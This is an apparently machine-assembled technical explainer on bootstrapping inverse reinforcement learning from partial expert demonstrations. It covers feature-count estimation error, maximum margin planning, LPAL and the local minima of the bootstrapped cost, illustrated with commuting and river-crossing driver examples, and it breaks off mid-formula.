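# Bootstrapping inverse reinforcement learning when demonstrations cover only part of a large state space

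## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what is missing when the expert visits few states?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from its behavior. It takes a record of behavior, usually a human expert's, and finds a reward function under which that behavior makes sense as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, turning a given reward function into behavior. Engineers use IRL when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can define good performance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter maneuvers, route prediction for taxis and the anticipation of pedestrians' movements among the uses of IRL.

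An expert's demonstrations rarely cover every situation. A taxi driver who knows a city well still drives down only some of its streets, and a few weeks of GPS logs include even fewer. A learner with only those logs has to infer what the driver would do and want everywhere else. One approach is bootstrapping, in which the learner uses its current estimate of the reward to fill in the actions the expert never showed, then uses the completed behavior to improve that estimate.

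### The model, with a driver in it

That model is the Markov decision process. Take a driver who crosses a town every morning from the same street to the same depot. The process has five parts:

- a state space, the set of all situations the agent could be in (here, the road segments of the town)
- a set of actions (the turns open to the driver at the end of a segment)
- the dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a): the probabilities with which action a in state s leads to each next state s′. A turn nearly always leads onto the road it points to, though roadworks may divert the car
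- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for each state and action
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γᵗ of its face value

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the car got there.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Every" matters, because a policy for this town includes a turn for streets the driver has never seen. The value of a policy π is the discounted sum of reward that it collects on average:

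V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value available. To find one, a planner computes for each state and action the quantity Q(s, a), the reward now plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b)

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. The equation uses the reward function and the dynamics but not an expert, so it determines the best action in every state, including states that no one has demonstrated.

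### Value is weights times feature counts

A large town has too many road segments to learn a separate reward for each, so most IRL methods describe segments by features and give each feature a weight. The reward is then linear in the features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. Suppose the driver cares about two features, minutes of driving and stop signs. Both weights are negative because the driver wants less of each.

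The occupancy of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it is in each state and takes each action there. If the driver enters a segment once per trip, always as the third segment, its occupancy is γ². Multiply each occupancy by the features of that state and action, add up, and the result is the policy's feature counts, μ(π), the expected discounted sum of each feature along the way. Since the weights are the same everywhere, they come out of the sum:

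V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

So for any given weights, a policy's feature counts are all we need to know about it to calculate its value.

A small numerical example illustrates the identity. The home street takes 1 minute. From there the driver can take the ring road, which has two 3-minute segments and no stop signs, or go through the center, which has two 2-minute segments with one stop sign on each. In this example, γ is 0.9 and each minute carries a penalty of 1.

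| Route | Minutes (discounted) | Stop signs (discounted) | Value if a stop sign costs 2 | Value if a stop sign costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 6.13 | 0 | −6.13 | −6.13 |
| Center | 4.42 | 1.71 | −7.84 | −5.28 |

The ring road is the better route in one column and the center in the other. The two routes tie when the penalty for a stop sign is exactly 1, so if a driver always takes the ring road, we can infer that they consider a stop sign at least as bad as a minute of driving. This is a small example of inverse inference. The driver's choice is consistent with any penalty of 1 or more, and in general many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that is zero everywhere and makes all behavior equally good.

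Real drivers sometimes take the worse road, so many methods assume a soft-optimal expert, who takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. In one common form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β sets how strongly the expert favors better actions. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) used this form for its learner's policies. With a stop sign at 2 and β at 1, the driver above takes the ring road on about 85 percent of mornings. With β at 3, that rises to more than 99 percent.

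### Why not copy the actions?

Behavior cloning uses demonstrations more directly than inverse reinforcement learning does. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It doesn't need a dynamics model, reward features or a planner, and it is often the sensible choice where demonstrations are dense.

It does poorly in states that the expert didn't visit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls this problem covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states that the learner meets when it acts for itself. The learner's own mistakes produce the mismatch. A cloned driver with a 1 in 100 chance of a wrong turn at each junction has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in 100 junctions, and the car may then be on a street that the expert never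 used. The clone has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the streets the expert used.

Neu and Szepesvári describe the same problem in terms of the data. One could estimate the expert's policy by counting how often the expert took each action in each state. But in a large state space, unless the sample is enormous, many states have a count of zero, and the estimate is undefined there. The counts therefore give only a partial expert policy, which covers the states the expert visited.

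A reward function can avoid this problem because a planner can optimize it again from any state. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never visited. A learner that has inferred a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply it wherever it can read the signs. Arora and Doshi add that a reward still applies when the dynamics change. If the roads ice over, the old policy may be useless, but the goal is still to arrive safely and on time.

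To gain this advantage, the learner must know or estimate the dynamics, solve a planning problem each time it revises the reward, and have features that mean the same thing in the new place as in the old. If the expert avoided stop signs only because they stood in neighborhoods with bad road surfaces, a learner with no feature for road surface will learn to avoid stop signs even where the roads are good.

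### The first two methods

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend on the state alone, the condition is short. Let M be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, Mₐ the same table for a learner who takes some other action a in every state, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

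(M − Mₐ)(I − γM)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in each state. The product (I − γM)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the expert carries on from there, so the inequality requires the expert's action to lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any alternative leads to.

Many reward functions pass this test, so Ng and Russell favored those that make the expert's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin. They also favored small rewards over large ones. Their first two algorithms assume the learner knows the expert's entire policy. One handles a finite set of states, and the other handles a linear reward function over a state space that may be infinite.

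The third covers what they called the more realistic case, where the expert is known only through a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* lays out its steps. The learner starts with a random policy and finds weights under which the expert's average return exceeds that of every policy found so far by as much as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool, and repeats. This takes little computation because the value identity lets the learner score the recorded trajectories under any candidate weights by adding up their features.

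Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept much of that loop but changed the goal. They sought only a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, without trying to recover that reward. Matching feature counts is enough for this. If the learner's feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then the two policies' values w · μ differ by at most ε for any true weight vector w of length at most 1. The learner can therefore match the expert's minutes and stop signs while being quite wrong about why he drives as he does.

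In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with copying the expert. The world was a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which a move failed 30 percent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 256 cells, put rewards in a few of the blocks, and gave the IRL learner one feature per block. Another method, "mimic the expert," repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The IRL learner came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, while the mimic needed far more. Two other methods used one rule for a whole block, either the expert's most frequent action there or the expert's mix of actions. They did better than the mimic at first but never matched the expert, because one rule is too coarse for 256 cells.

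The result favors learning rewards over copying actions, but the setting suited reward learning. The grid has 16,384 cells, and a trajectory of a hundred steps touches fewer than 1 percent of them. The learner could work with so little coverage because the experimenters gave it two advantages. They used one weight for each block of cells, so a reward inferred from a single cell applied to 255 others, and they provided the exact dynamics, which let the learner plan a route to the block.

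### What partial coverage takes away

Real state spaces are much larger. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) deals with hundreds of millions of states and a comparable number of demonstration trajectories, and reports a 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality at global scale. Even that many trajectories cover only a small fraction of the possible situations, because the right turn depends on the driver's destination, and 100 million road segments make 10 quadrillion pairs of segment and destination. As Arora and Doshi note, the number of states in general grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. If a state includes the time of day, the traffic and the weather as well as the driver's position, a driver will rarely be in the same state twice.

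What the learner then lacks comes under separate heads, which are easy to confuse because they all show up as missing data.

The feature counts may be wrong. The learner estimates them by averaging over recorded trips, and ten trips will probably not include a diversion that happens one morning in fifty, so the estimate leaves out the extra stop signs on that route. More recordings of the same driver on the same commute will reduce this error.

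With endless recordings of the commute, the learner could know its feature counts exactly and still not know which way the driver would turn on streets the recordings never cover, such as those across the river. Some methods can't work without those missing actions. Ng and Russell's condition uses the table M, which has a row for every state, and the row for a state can't be filled in if the expert's action there is unknown. Other methods match the expert's policy state by state. Arora and Doshi note that these are especially sensitive to missing states, which make the optimization problem nonconvex, so a search can settle on a poor answer. Bootstrapping assumes that the driver would act on the same preferences across the river as at home, and uses the current estimate of those preferences to fill in the missing turns.

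Even a complete list of the driver's actions might not reveal the driver's preferences. If the town has no toll roads, every turn the driver makes is consistent with any attitude to tolls. The weight the learner gives a feature like this then comes from its algorithm or its starting assumptions.

Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, a highway simulator, gives an example of this. One of them drove in the middle lane for two minutes, ignoring all other cars. The learned policy also stayed in the middle lane the whole time and hit other cars about as often. Its weights were +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. The demonstration included no driving in the other lanes or off the road, and Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. But if the middle lane were closed,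 a planner that relied on these lane weights would drive off the road rather than use either open lane.

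## Why do a few trajectories give misleading feature counts?

An expert's feature counts are averages over everything that could happen while the expert acts, and a recording holds only what did happen. IRL methods with linear rewards usually estimate the counts with a plain average. Given M recorded trajectories of H steps each, the estimate is

μ̂_E = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

where the inner sum runs over the steps of trajectory m. The learner adds up the discounted features along each recording and averages the totals. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that an average over random samples replaces an exact calculation. Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004, and it is still common. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025), on inferring rewards in very large populations of agents, relies on the same kind of average and leaves the analysis of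 its error on finite samples to future work.

*Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010) identifies three problems with estimating the expert's feature counts from demonstrated trajectories. The estimate can be far off when trajectories are scarce. It covers a finite number of steps, but the learner compares it with counts over an infinite horizon. It also ignores the dynamics, even when the learner knows them.

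### Too few trajectories

Suppose the dynamics carry an expert into a side region on one run in ten, whatever the expert intends. The chance that ten recorded runs all miss the region is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and the estimated count of any feature found only there is then zero. The chance that two or more of the ten runs enter the region is 26 percent, and the estimated count is then roughly double the true one or higher. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing the region below 5 percent.

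With many such places, the learner is more likely to miss at least one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a general bound. If the expert can reach n states and a run visits each with probability at least p, the probability that N runs miss at least one state is at most n(1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 states and p = 0.1, the bound falls to 5 percent after 94 runs. For p = 0.001, reaching 5 percent takes about 9,900 runs.

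A learner can have good feature counts without having seen every state, so Abbeel and Ng asked a different question: how many trajectories are enough for the learner's policy to come within ε of the expert's value? With k features, and with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

M ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

For 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, δ = 0.05 and an ε of 10 (a tenth of the largest possible value), this bound comes to about 100,000 trajectories. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed the factor k in front, which lowers the bound to about 14,000 if there are no other sources of error. Under either bound, halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

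These are worst-case figures. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld learner needed only a few trajectories, probably because a run that drifted off course often stayed in the same block of cells, which left the feature count unchanged.

### Recordings that stop too soon

If a feature equals 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, as in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, the feature's count is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Recording only 50 steps gives (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 39.5. More recordings of the same length don't help, since ten thousand 50-step runs also average about 39.5.

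The shortfall is in the counts for whatever the expert does late, which does more harm than shrinking every feature count in proportion. For example, an expert might spend 40 steps on the road and then stay at the destination for good. The true counts are 33.1 for being on the road and 66.9 for being at the destination, but a 50-step recording gives 33.1 and 6.4. The estimate makes being at the destination look like a minor part of the behavior, even though it was the purpose of the trip.

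Syed and Schapire give ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps as the recording length that keeps this error below ε. In the example above, keeping the error to at most 1 requires 461 steps per recording. This error doesn't arise if the task ends before the recording does, as a commute does at the depot, because there is nothing left to count.

### Chance events that look like choices

Feature counts depend on both the expert's policy and the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, so is the 0.1 chance of slipping into the side region, even if none of the ten recordings shows a slip. Averaging feature counts over the recordings ignores this known probability and in effect estimates it again from ten runs.

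If the learner also knew the expert's whole policy π_E, it wouldn't need the average at all. Let x(s) be the expert's occupancy of state s, summed over actions, and d₀(s) the probability of starting there. Then

x(s) = d₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′) π_E(a | s′) P(s | s′, a)

where the sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. The equation balances the flow of visits into each state, and is known as a Bellman flow constraint. There is one linear equation per state, and solving them gives the occupancies and hence the exact feature counts. A partial expert policy leaves gaps in π_E, so the learner can't solve the system until bootstrapping or some other method has filled them.

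Chance variation in the counts can even lead a learner away from actions it has seen the expert take. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) give an example with two states, A and B, in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*. The expert takes the same action in both states, and that action leads to A or B with equal probability. Behavior cloning learns the expert's choice at once. But ten random outcomes split evenly between A and B only about a quarter of the time, and about a third of the time one state comes up at least seven times. If B comes up too often in the recordings, a learner that tries to match the frequencies must sometimes take the other action in B, which the expert never took.

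Swamy and colleagues proved that noise in the counts can reduce a learner's reward by an amount proportional to H/√N, where H is the number of steps in a run and N is the number of runs. Cloning's worst-case loss is proportional to |S|H²/N for |S| states, because a clone that strays from the demonstrated states may not return to them. The upper limit on the loss from matching is proportional to H√(|S|/N). Ignoring constants, matching noisy counts therefore has a better worst-case guarantee than cloning until N reaches about |S|H². For 100 states and 50 steps, that is 250,000 runs.

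The two can also work together. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for known dynamics and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time. It splits the recordings in half. The learner copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half, and the dynamics give exact probabilities for as long as a run stays within those states. The second half is needed only to estimate what happens on runs that leave them. This lowers the worst-case loss to the order of |S|H^{3/2}/N. Swamy and colleagues get a similar effect with a simulator by replaying the expert's known actions many times and averaging the results. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) adapts the estimator to learners that can sample the environment but don't know its dynamics.

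None of these methods requires the expert to be good at the task. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that assuming an optimal expert can reduce the loss. With known dynamics and at least three states, no method can improve on a loss of H^{3/2}/N in general. But if the expert is optimal, a learner can reduce the loss to the order of 1/N in three-state problems that give reward only at the end, so the loss no longer grows with the length of the run. This case is narrow, but it supports the idea behind bootstrapping, that an expert's competence is evidence about its unrecorded actions.

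### Two algorithms that depend on the counts

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, looked for weights under which the expert beats every alternative policy by a margin, and required a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. Let L(π) measure the disagreement, for example as the expected discounted number of steps on which π takes a different action from the expert. Maximum margin planning (MMP) minimizes the cost

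c(w) = max over π of [ w · μ(π) + L(π) ] − w · μ_E + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Each alternative policy in the maximum gets a bonus for disagreeing with the expert, so the expert's policy has to score higher by at least that bonus. If it does, the expert's own policy attains the maximum and gets no bonus, so the first two terms cancel. The last term keeps the weights small. Ratliff and colleagues also allow a version that squares the difference between the first two terms.

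The cost is convex, but it has kinks where one alternative overtakes another, and no gradient exists at a kink. The algorithm uses a subgradient instead, which is the slope of any plane that touches the surface at that point without rising above it. If π⁺ is the policy that attains the maximum, one subgradient is

g = μ(π⁺) − μ_E + λw

Each round finds π⁺ with an ordinary planner, computes g, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

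The commute from the first section illustrates one round. The driver takes the ring road, which has discounted counts of 6.13 minutes and no stop signs. The alternative through the center has counts of 4.42 and 1.71. The routes part at a single turn on the first step, so the center has a disagreement of 1. With both weights at zero, the center has the highest score because of its bonus, and g is (−1.71, 1.71). A step of size 0.5 gives weights of +0.86 for minutes and −0.86 for stop signs. The ring road now wins by more than the required margin, but the weights imply that the driver enjoys long drives. Ratliff and colleagues let the designer rule this out by forbidding positive weights. The weight for minutes then becomes zero, and the ring road still wins by more than the required margin.

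If the learner uses μ̂_E in place of μ_E, the same error enters g in every round, so further rounds can't average it out. With the 50-step recording, for example, the subgradient for the feature worth 1 at every step includes 100 − 39.5 = 60.5 even when π⁺ is exactly the expert's policy. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering that feature's weight although the behavior already matches.

Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, introduced, finds a policy without estimating weights. It assumes that the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the designer must already know which features are good. (A penalty can enter as a feature with its sign reversed.) The learner's advantage over the expert in value is then a weighted average of its advantages in the separate feature counts, and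 can't be less than the smallest of them. LPAL makes that smallest advantage, B, as large as possible:

maximize B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ x(s, a) φᵢ(s, a) − μ̂_E,ᵢ for every feature i
- Σₐ x(s, a) = d₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The second and third lines apply the same flow constraints to the learner's occupancies x(s, a). In each state, the learner then takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the state's total occupancy. With exact counts, B is never negative, because the learner could choose the expert's policy, which gives B = 0.

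Syed and colleagues proved that the learner does nearly as well as the expert, or better, if each estimated count is close to the true one. Because they were studying computing time, they used the expert's exact values in their gridworld tests, so those tests provide no evidence about small samples.

If the recordings stop after 50 steps, a policy that collects 39.5 of the constant feature appears to equal an expert who collects 100. Inflated counts also cause errors. Because B depends only on the worst feature, a single inflated count can determine the whole solution. For example, if two of ten runs slipped into the side region by accident, the program may send the learner there to match the inflated count.

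### From wrong counts to wrong weights

Boularias and Chaib-Draa's Proposition 1 says how far an error in the counts can move the weights that MMP returns. Let ŵ be the weights it finds from the estimated counts, w_E the weights it would find from the exact ones, and Δμ = μ̂_E − μ_E the error in the counts. Write V_L(w) for the maximum in the cost function. Choose a distance ε. If every w at distance ε from ŵ satisfies

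‖Δμ‖ < [ V_L(w) − V_L(ŵ) + (ŵ − w) · μ̂_E + (λ/2)(‖w‖² − ‖ŵ‖²) ] / ε

then ŵ lies within ε of w_E.

The numerator is the estimated cost at w minus the estimated cost at ŵ, where the estimated cost is lowest. Switching to the exact counts adds w · Δμ to the cost, which tilts the cost surface without changing its curvature. At distance ε from ŵ, the tilt can reduce the difference in cost between w and ŵ by at most ε‖Δμ‖. If the estimated cost rises by more than that in every direction, the exact cost is higher everywhere at distance ε than it is at ŵ. Since the exact cost is convex, its minimum must be less than ε from ŵ.

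A small error in the counts can therefore move the weights a long way if the bowl is shallow, but not if it is steep. The tolerated error in the counts grows with ε, although Boularias and Chaib-Draa describe it as decreasing. The λ term alone makes the bowl rise by at least λε²/2, so the error in the weights is at most 2‖Δμ‖/λ. A larger λ tightens this limit but also pulls all the weights toward zero. Without the λ term, the bowl is made of flat facets and its lowest point is at a corner. A small error in the counts may then leave the weights unchanged, while a slightly larger one can make them jump to a different corner.

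The proposition compares ŵ with the weights MMP would have found from perfect counts, and those weights may still differ from the expert's real preferences. It is also hard to check directly, because each value of V_L requires solving a planning problem. A corollary allows upper and lower bounds instead, which take less computation.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a method that models the expert as soft-optimal. Their cost function has the same form as MMP's, but its bonus is for randomness in the policy instead of disagreement. They show that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, without assuming that the demonstrations cover every state. But they measure the error by the curvature of the cost, so errors in directions where the cost is nearly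 flat hardly count, and the weights can still be badly wrong in those directions.

### When the plain average is good enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compare their method, which uses averaged features, with one that chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The two methods are equivalent on any dataset if the dynamics are deterministic. If the dynamics are random, the methods differ by a term that measures how much better or worse each next state was than the average for that action. The average of this term approaches zero as the number of recorded runs grows, but it is usually not zero with only ten runs.

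A single recording gives the exact feature counts, apart from any steps after it ends, if the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state is fixed and the expert never varies. Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP in nearly these conditions, planning routes for outdoor robots over maps made from satellite images and laser scans. One example path was enough to teach the planner to follow roads, and another taught it to choose routes hidden among trees. Both tests were on a part of the map it hadn't trained on.

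A learner can tolerate less randomness when runs are longer. If each move fails 1 time in 10,000, then 99.5 percent of 50-step runs go exactly as the expert intended. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, about 60 percent do. At 1 in 10, the rate in Boularias and Chaib-Draa's gridworlds, about one run in 200 does.

Even with some randomness, a few trajectories can be enough if they all start in the same state and few other states are reachable from it. Boularias and Chaib-Draa tested this with a simulated racing car. On one track the car always started in the same place, so a few 20-step recordings covered most of the states it could reach, and MMP did well with the plain average. On a second track the car started at a random position, which made every state reachable, and MMP with the plain average failed to learn a good policy even though the recordings were twice as long.

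## How does bootstrapping from a partial expert policy work?

Boularias and Chaib-Draa calculated the expert's feature counts from the flow constraints instead of averaging over the recordings. This calculation requires a complete policy, but the recordings supply the expert's actions only in the visited states. In every other state, the learner assumes that the expert would take the best action under the current reward estimate. The completed policy gives new feature counts, which change the reward estimate, and this may change some of the assumed actions.

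One recorded visit to a state is enough for this, because the learner uses the recording only to find out what the expert does there. It uses the dynamics to calculate how often the expert reaches that state.

The word "bootstrapping" has other uses in this field. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024), it means training a learner's value estimates on the expert's recorded steps. This speeds up training but doesn't fill in missing actions.

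### One round of the method

The learner starts with the expert's actions in Sₑ, the set of visited states, along with the dynamics, the features and some initial weights w. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the best alternative policy π⁺, as in ordinary maximum margin planning (MMP). All actions are open in all states, and the policy gets a bonus for disagreeing with the expert.
2. Find the completed expert policy π̂. This is another planning problem with the same weights and no bonus, in which the expert's action is the only one open in a visited state.
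3. Calculate the feature counts of both policies from the flow constraints.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the subgradient g = μ(π⁺) − μ(π̂) + λw.

Only step 2 is new. Its flow constraints are

x(s) = d₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′) π_E(a | s′) P(s | s′, a) + γ Σ x(u, a) P(s | u, a)

where s′ runs over the visited states, u runs over the unvisited states, and both sums include all actions. As before, the occupancies x(s, a) can't be negative and must add up to x(s) in each state. The expert's known actions determine how the flow leaves a visited state, while the planner chooses how it leaves an unvisited one. The planner also looks beyond the gap. On a street that the recordings never show, it picks the turn that works out best given that the driver will behave as recorded once back on familiar roads.

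The cost function becomes

c(w) = max over all π of [ w · μ(π) + L(π) ] − max over π in Π_E of w · μ(π) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where Π_E is the set of policies that take the expert's action in every visited state. Ordinary MMP has a fixed term, w · μ_E, in place of the second maximum. A round takes about twice as much computation as before, since there are now two planning problems to solve.

The learner can't measure disagreement in a state where it doesn't know the expert's action. Boularias and Chaib-Draa define the bonus as 1 − π_E(a | s), which is undefined in states the expert didn't visit. A bound in one of their proofs suggests that they award the bonus only in visited states, and the calculations below do the same.

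### A river crossing with one gap

Suppose a driver's home street offers two turns. One leads to a ferry, and the other leads to a junction where the driver can take either a tunnel or a bridge. Every morning the tracker records the driver turning toward the junction and then loses its signal, so the junction never appears in the data. Let t be the weight on using the tunnel and b the weight on using the bridge. Give the ferry a reward of zero, ignore discounting, and count the turn to the ferry as one disagreement. Without the λ term, the cost is

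c(t, b) = max(t, b, 1) − max(t, b)

This is zero if t or b is at least 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus the larger of the two.

If the learner starts with t = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the completed driver takes the tunnel. The best alternative is the ferry, which scores 1 because of its bonus. The subgradient is (−1, 0), so a step of size 0.5 raises t to 0.7 and leaves b unchanged. Another step raises t to 1.2, which brings the objective to zero. If the learner starts with t = 0.1 and b = 0.2 instead, it ends with b = 1.2 and t still at 0.1. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.1 in the starting weights determines which crossing the learner infers the driver prefers. Each update reinforces that initial guess by raising the weight that started higher.

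The recordings do show that the driver prefers at least one of the two crossings to the ferry. Bootstrapping captures this preference, which the plain average misses. Since the recordings contain no tunnel or bridge, both counts are zero in the plain average, and MMP without the λ term can then only lower the two weights.

The "at least one" also makes the cost non-convex. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cost of zero, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a cost of 0.5, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than the average of the two ends. The completed driver switches crossings where t = b, and the cost has a ridge along that line. A small λ turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into separate minima, and a learner that moves downhill ends up at the one on its side of the ridge.

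A learner could avoid committing so early by treating the missing action as uncertain. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes methods that average the features over every possible completion of a trajectory's hidden part, using the previous round's weights to compute each completion's probability. With a soft-optimal driver and β at 1, the learner that started with t = 0.2 and b = 0.1 would raise t by 0.26 and b by 0.24 in its first step, instead of raising t by 0.5.

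Those methods deal with gaps inside a recorded trip, which are easier to fill. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, give the example of vehicles with intermittent GPS signals. If the tracker regained its signal at the far end of the bridge, the learner would have nothing to guess. Filling such gaps seems to help. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) cites earlier work in which inferring the hidden steps gave better results than ignoring them. Bootstrapping, by contrast, has to fill in actions with no recording on the other side of the gap, often for many states at once.

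### How many local minima?

Boularias and Chaib-Draa proved that the cost without the λ term has at most |A|^(|S| − |Sₑ|) different local minima, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states and |Sₑ| the number of visited states. This is the number of ways to assign one action to each unvisited state. Each assignment is best in some region of the weights, though that region may be empty. Within a region the completed policy stays the same, so the cost is convex there and all the local minima in that region have the same cost. The river crossing has one unvisited state with two actions, so the bound is two.

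The bound falls as the demonstrations cover more states. If they cover every state, it equals 1 and the cost is the convex cost of ordinary MMP. But the bound is enormous even for small problems. For example, ten 50-step runs can visit at most 500 of the 576 cells in a 24 by 24 grid. With four actions and at least 76 unvisited cells, the bound is at least 4⁷⁶, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. The actual number is probably far smaller when there are few features, because many assignments have the same feature counts and many others aren't the best under any weights. Even so, the learner isn't guaranteed to reach a good minimum.

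*Structured Learning from Partial Annotations* (2012), which deals with training examples that have only some of their labels, also minimizes a difference of two convex functions. Its procedure holds the guess for the missing labels fixed, minimizes the resulting convex cost, and then revises the guess. The convex cost equals the true cost at the current weights and is never below it elsewhere, so a full round can't increase the true cost. The procedure converges to a local minimum or a saddle point. Boularias and Chaib-Draa revise the guess after every small step, which is simpler but doesn't guarantee that the cost never rises.

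*Generalized Majorization-Minimization* (2015) modifies the same procedure by using a random walk to choose among several possible guesses, instead of always using the best guess under the current weights. A similar change might make bootstrapped MMP less dependent on its starting weights, as might running it from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest cost. Neither would help with the river crossing, where both answers have the lowest possible cost.

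### Zero cost for the true reward, and for many others

The main theoretical result for bootstrapped MMP is Theorem 1 of Boularias and Chaib-Draa. If λ is zero and the expert's complete policy is the only optimal policy under some weights w*, then αw* is a local minimum of the cost for some positive number α.

To see why, let δ be the difference in value, under w*, between the expert's policy and the next-best deterministic policy. Multiplying the weights by α makes this difference αδ without changing the ranking of the policies. The bonus for disagreeing can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the discounted number of steps in an endless run. Once αδ is larger than that, no alternative can overtake the expert's policy even with its bonus. Both maxima in the cost then select the expert's policy, and the cost is zero at αw* and at all weights close to it. For example, if γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.5, any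 α above 200 is enough. (The published proof uses a looser bound on the bonus, which makes α larger than it needs to be.)

The theorem applies only when there is a single optimal policy, and even a simple gridworld can fail to meet this condition. If every cell of a block has the same reward, an agent in the middle of the best block can have several equally good moves.

If λ is zero and the learner awards no bonus in unvisited states, αw* is a global minimum of the cost, which is a stronger result than Theorem 1. The completed expert policy is one of the candidates in the first maximum and gets no bonus there, so the first maximum is at least as large as the second and the cost can't be negative. But the theorem settles little, because any weights under which every optimal policy takes the demonstrated actions in the visited states also have zero cost once they are multiplied by a large enough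 number, whatever they imply about the rest of the state space.

In the river example, the driver might take the tunnel out of fear of bridges, with true weights of t = 1.2 and b = −5. These weights have zero cost, but so do t = 0.1 and b = 1.2, under which a planner would send the car over the bridge every morning. The cost does exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, which incurs the largest possible disagreement with the expert. A positive λ favors smaller weights among those that fit, but the designer chose that preference, and it contains no information about the driver.

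The learner therefore must not treat its guesses as observations. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that changing the expert's action in a single state can shrink the set of rewards that fit from a continuum to just one, or expand it from one to a continuum. If the river learner recorded its guess of the tunnel as an observation, the cost would be zero only for weights with t at least 1 and at least b + 1, which would exclude every driver who prefers the bridge. Bootstrapped MMP avoids this by recomputing the guess in every round and giving no bonus for departing from it.

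### The linear programming version

Boularias and Chaib-Draa also adapted linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which looks for the policy whose worst advantage over the expert in any single feature count is as large as possible. LPAL has no reward estimate with which to guess the missing actions. Instead, the bootstrapped version compares the learner with the highest count of each feature that the expert could possibly have:

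maximize B, subject to B ≤ μᵢ(π) − Mᵢ for every feature i

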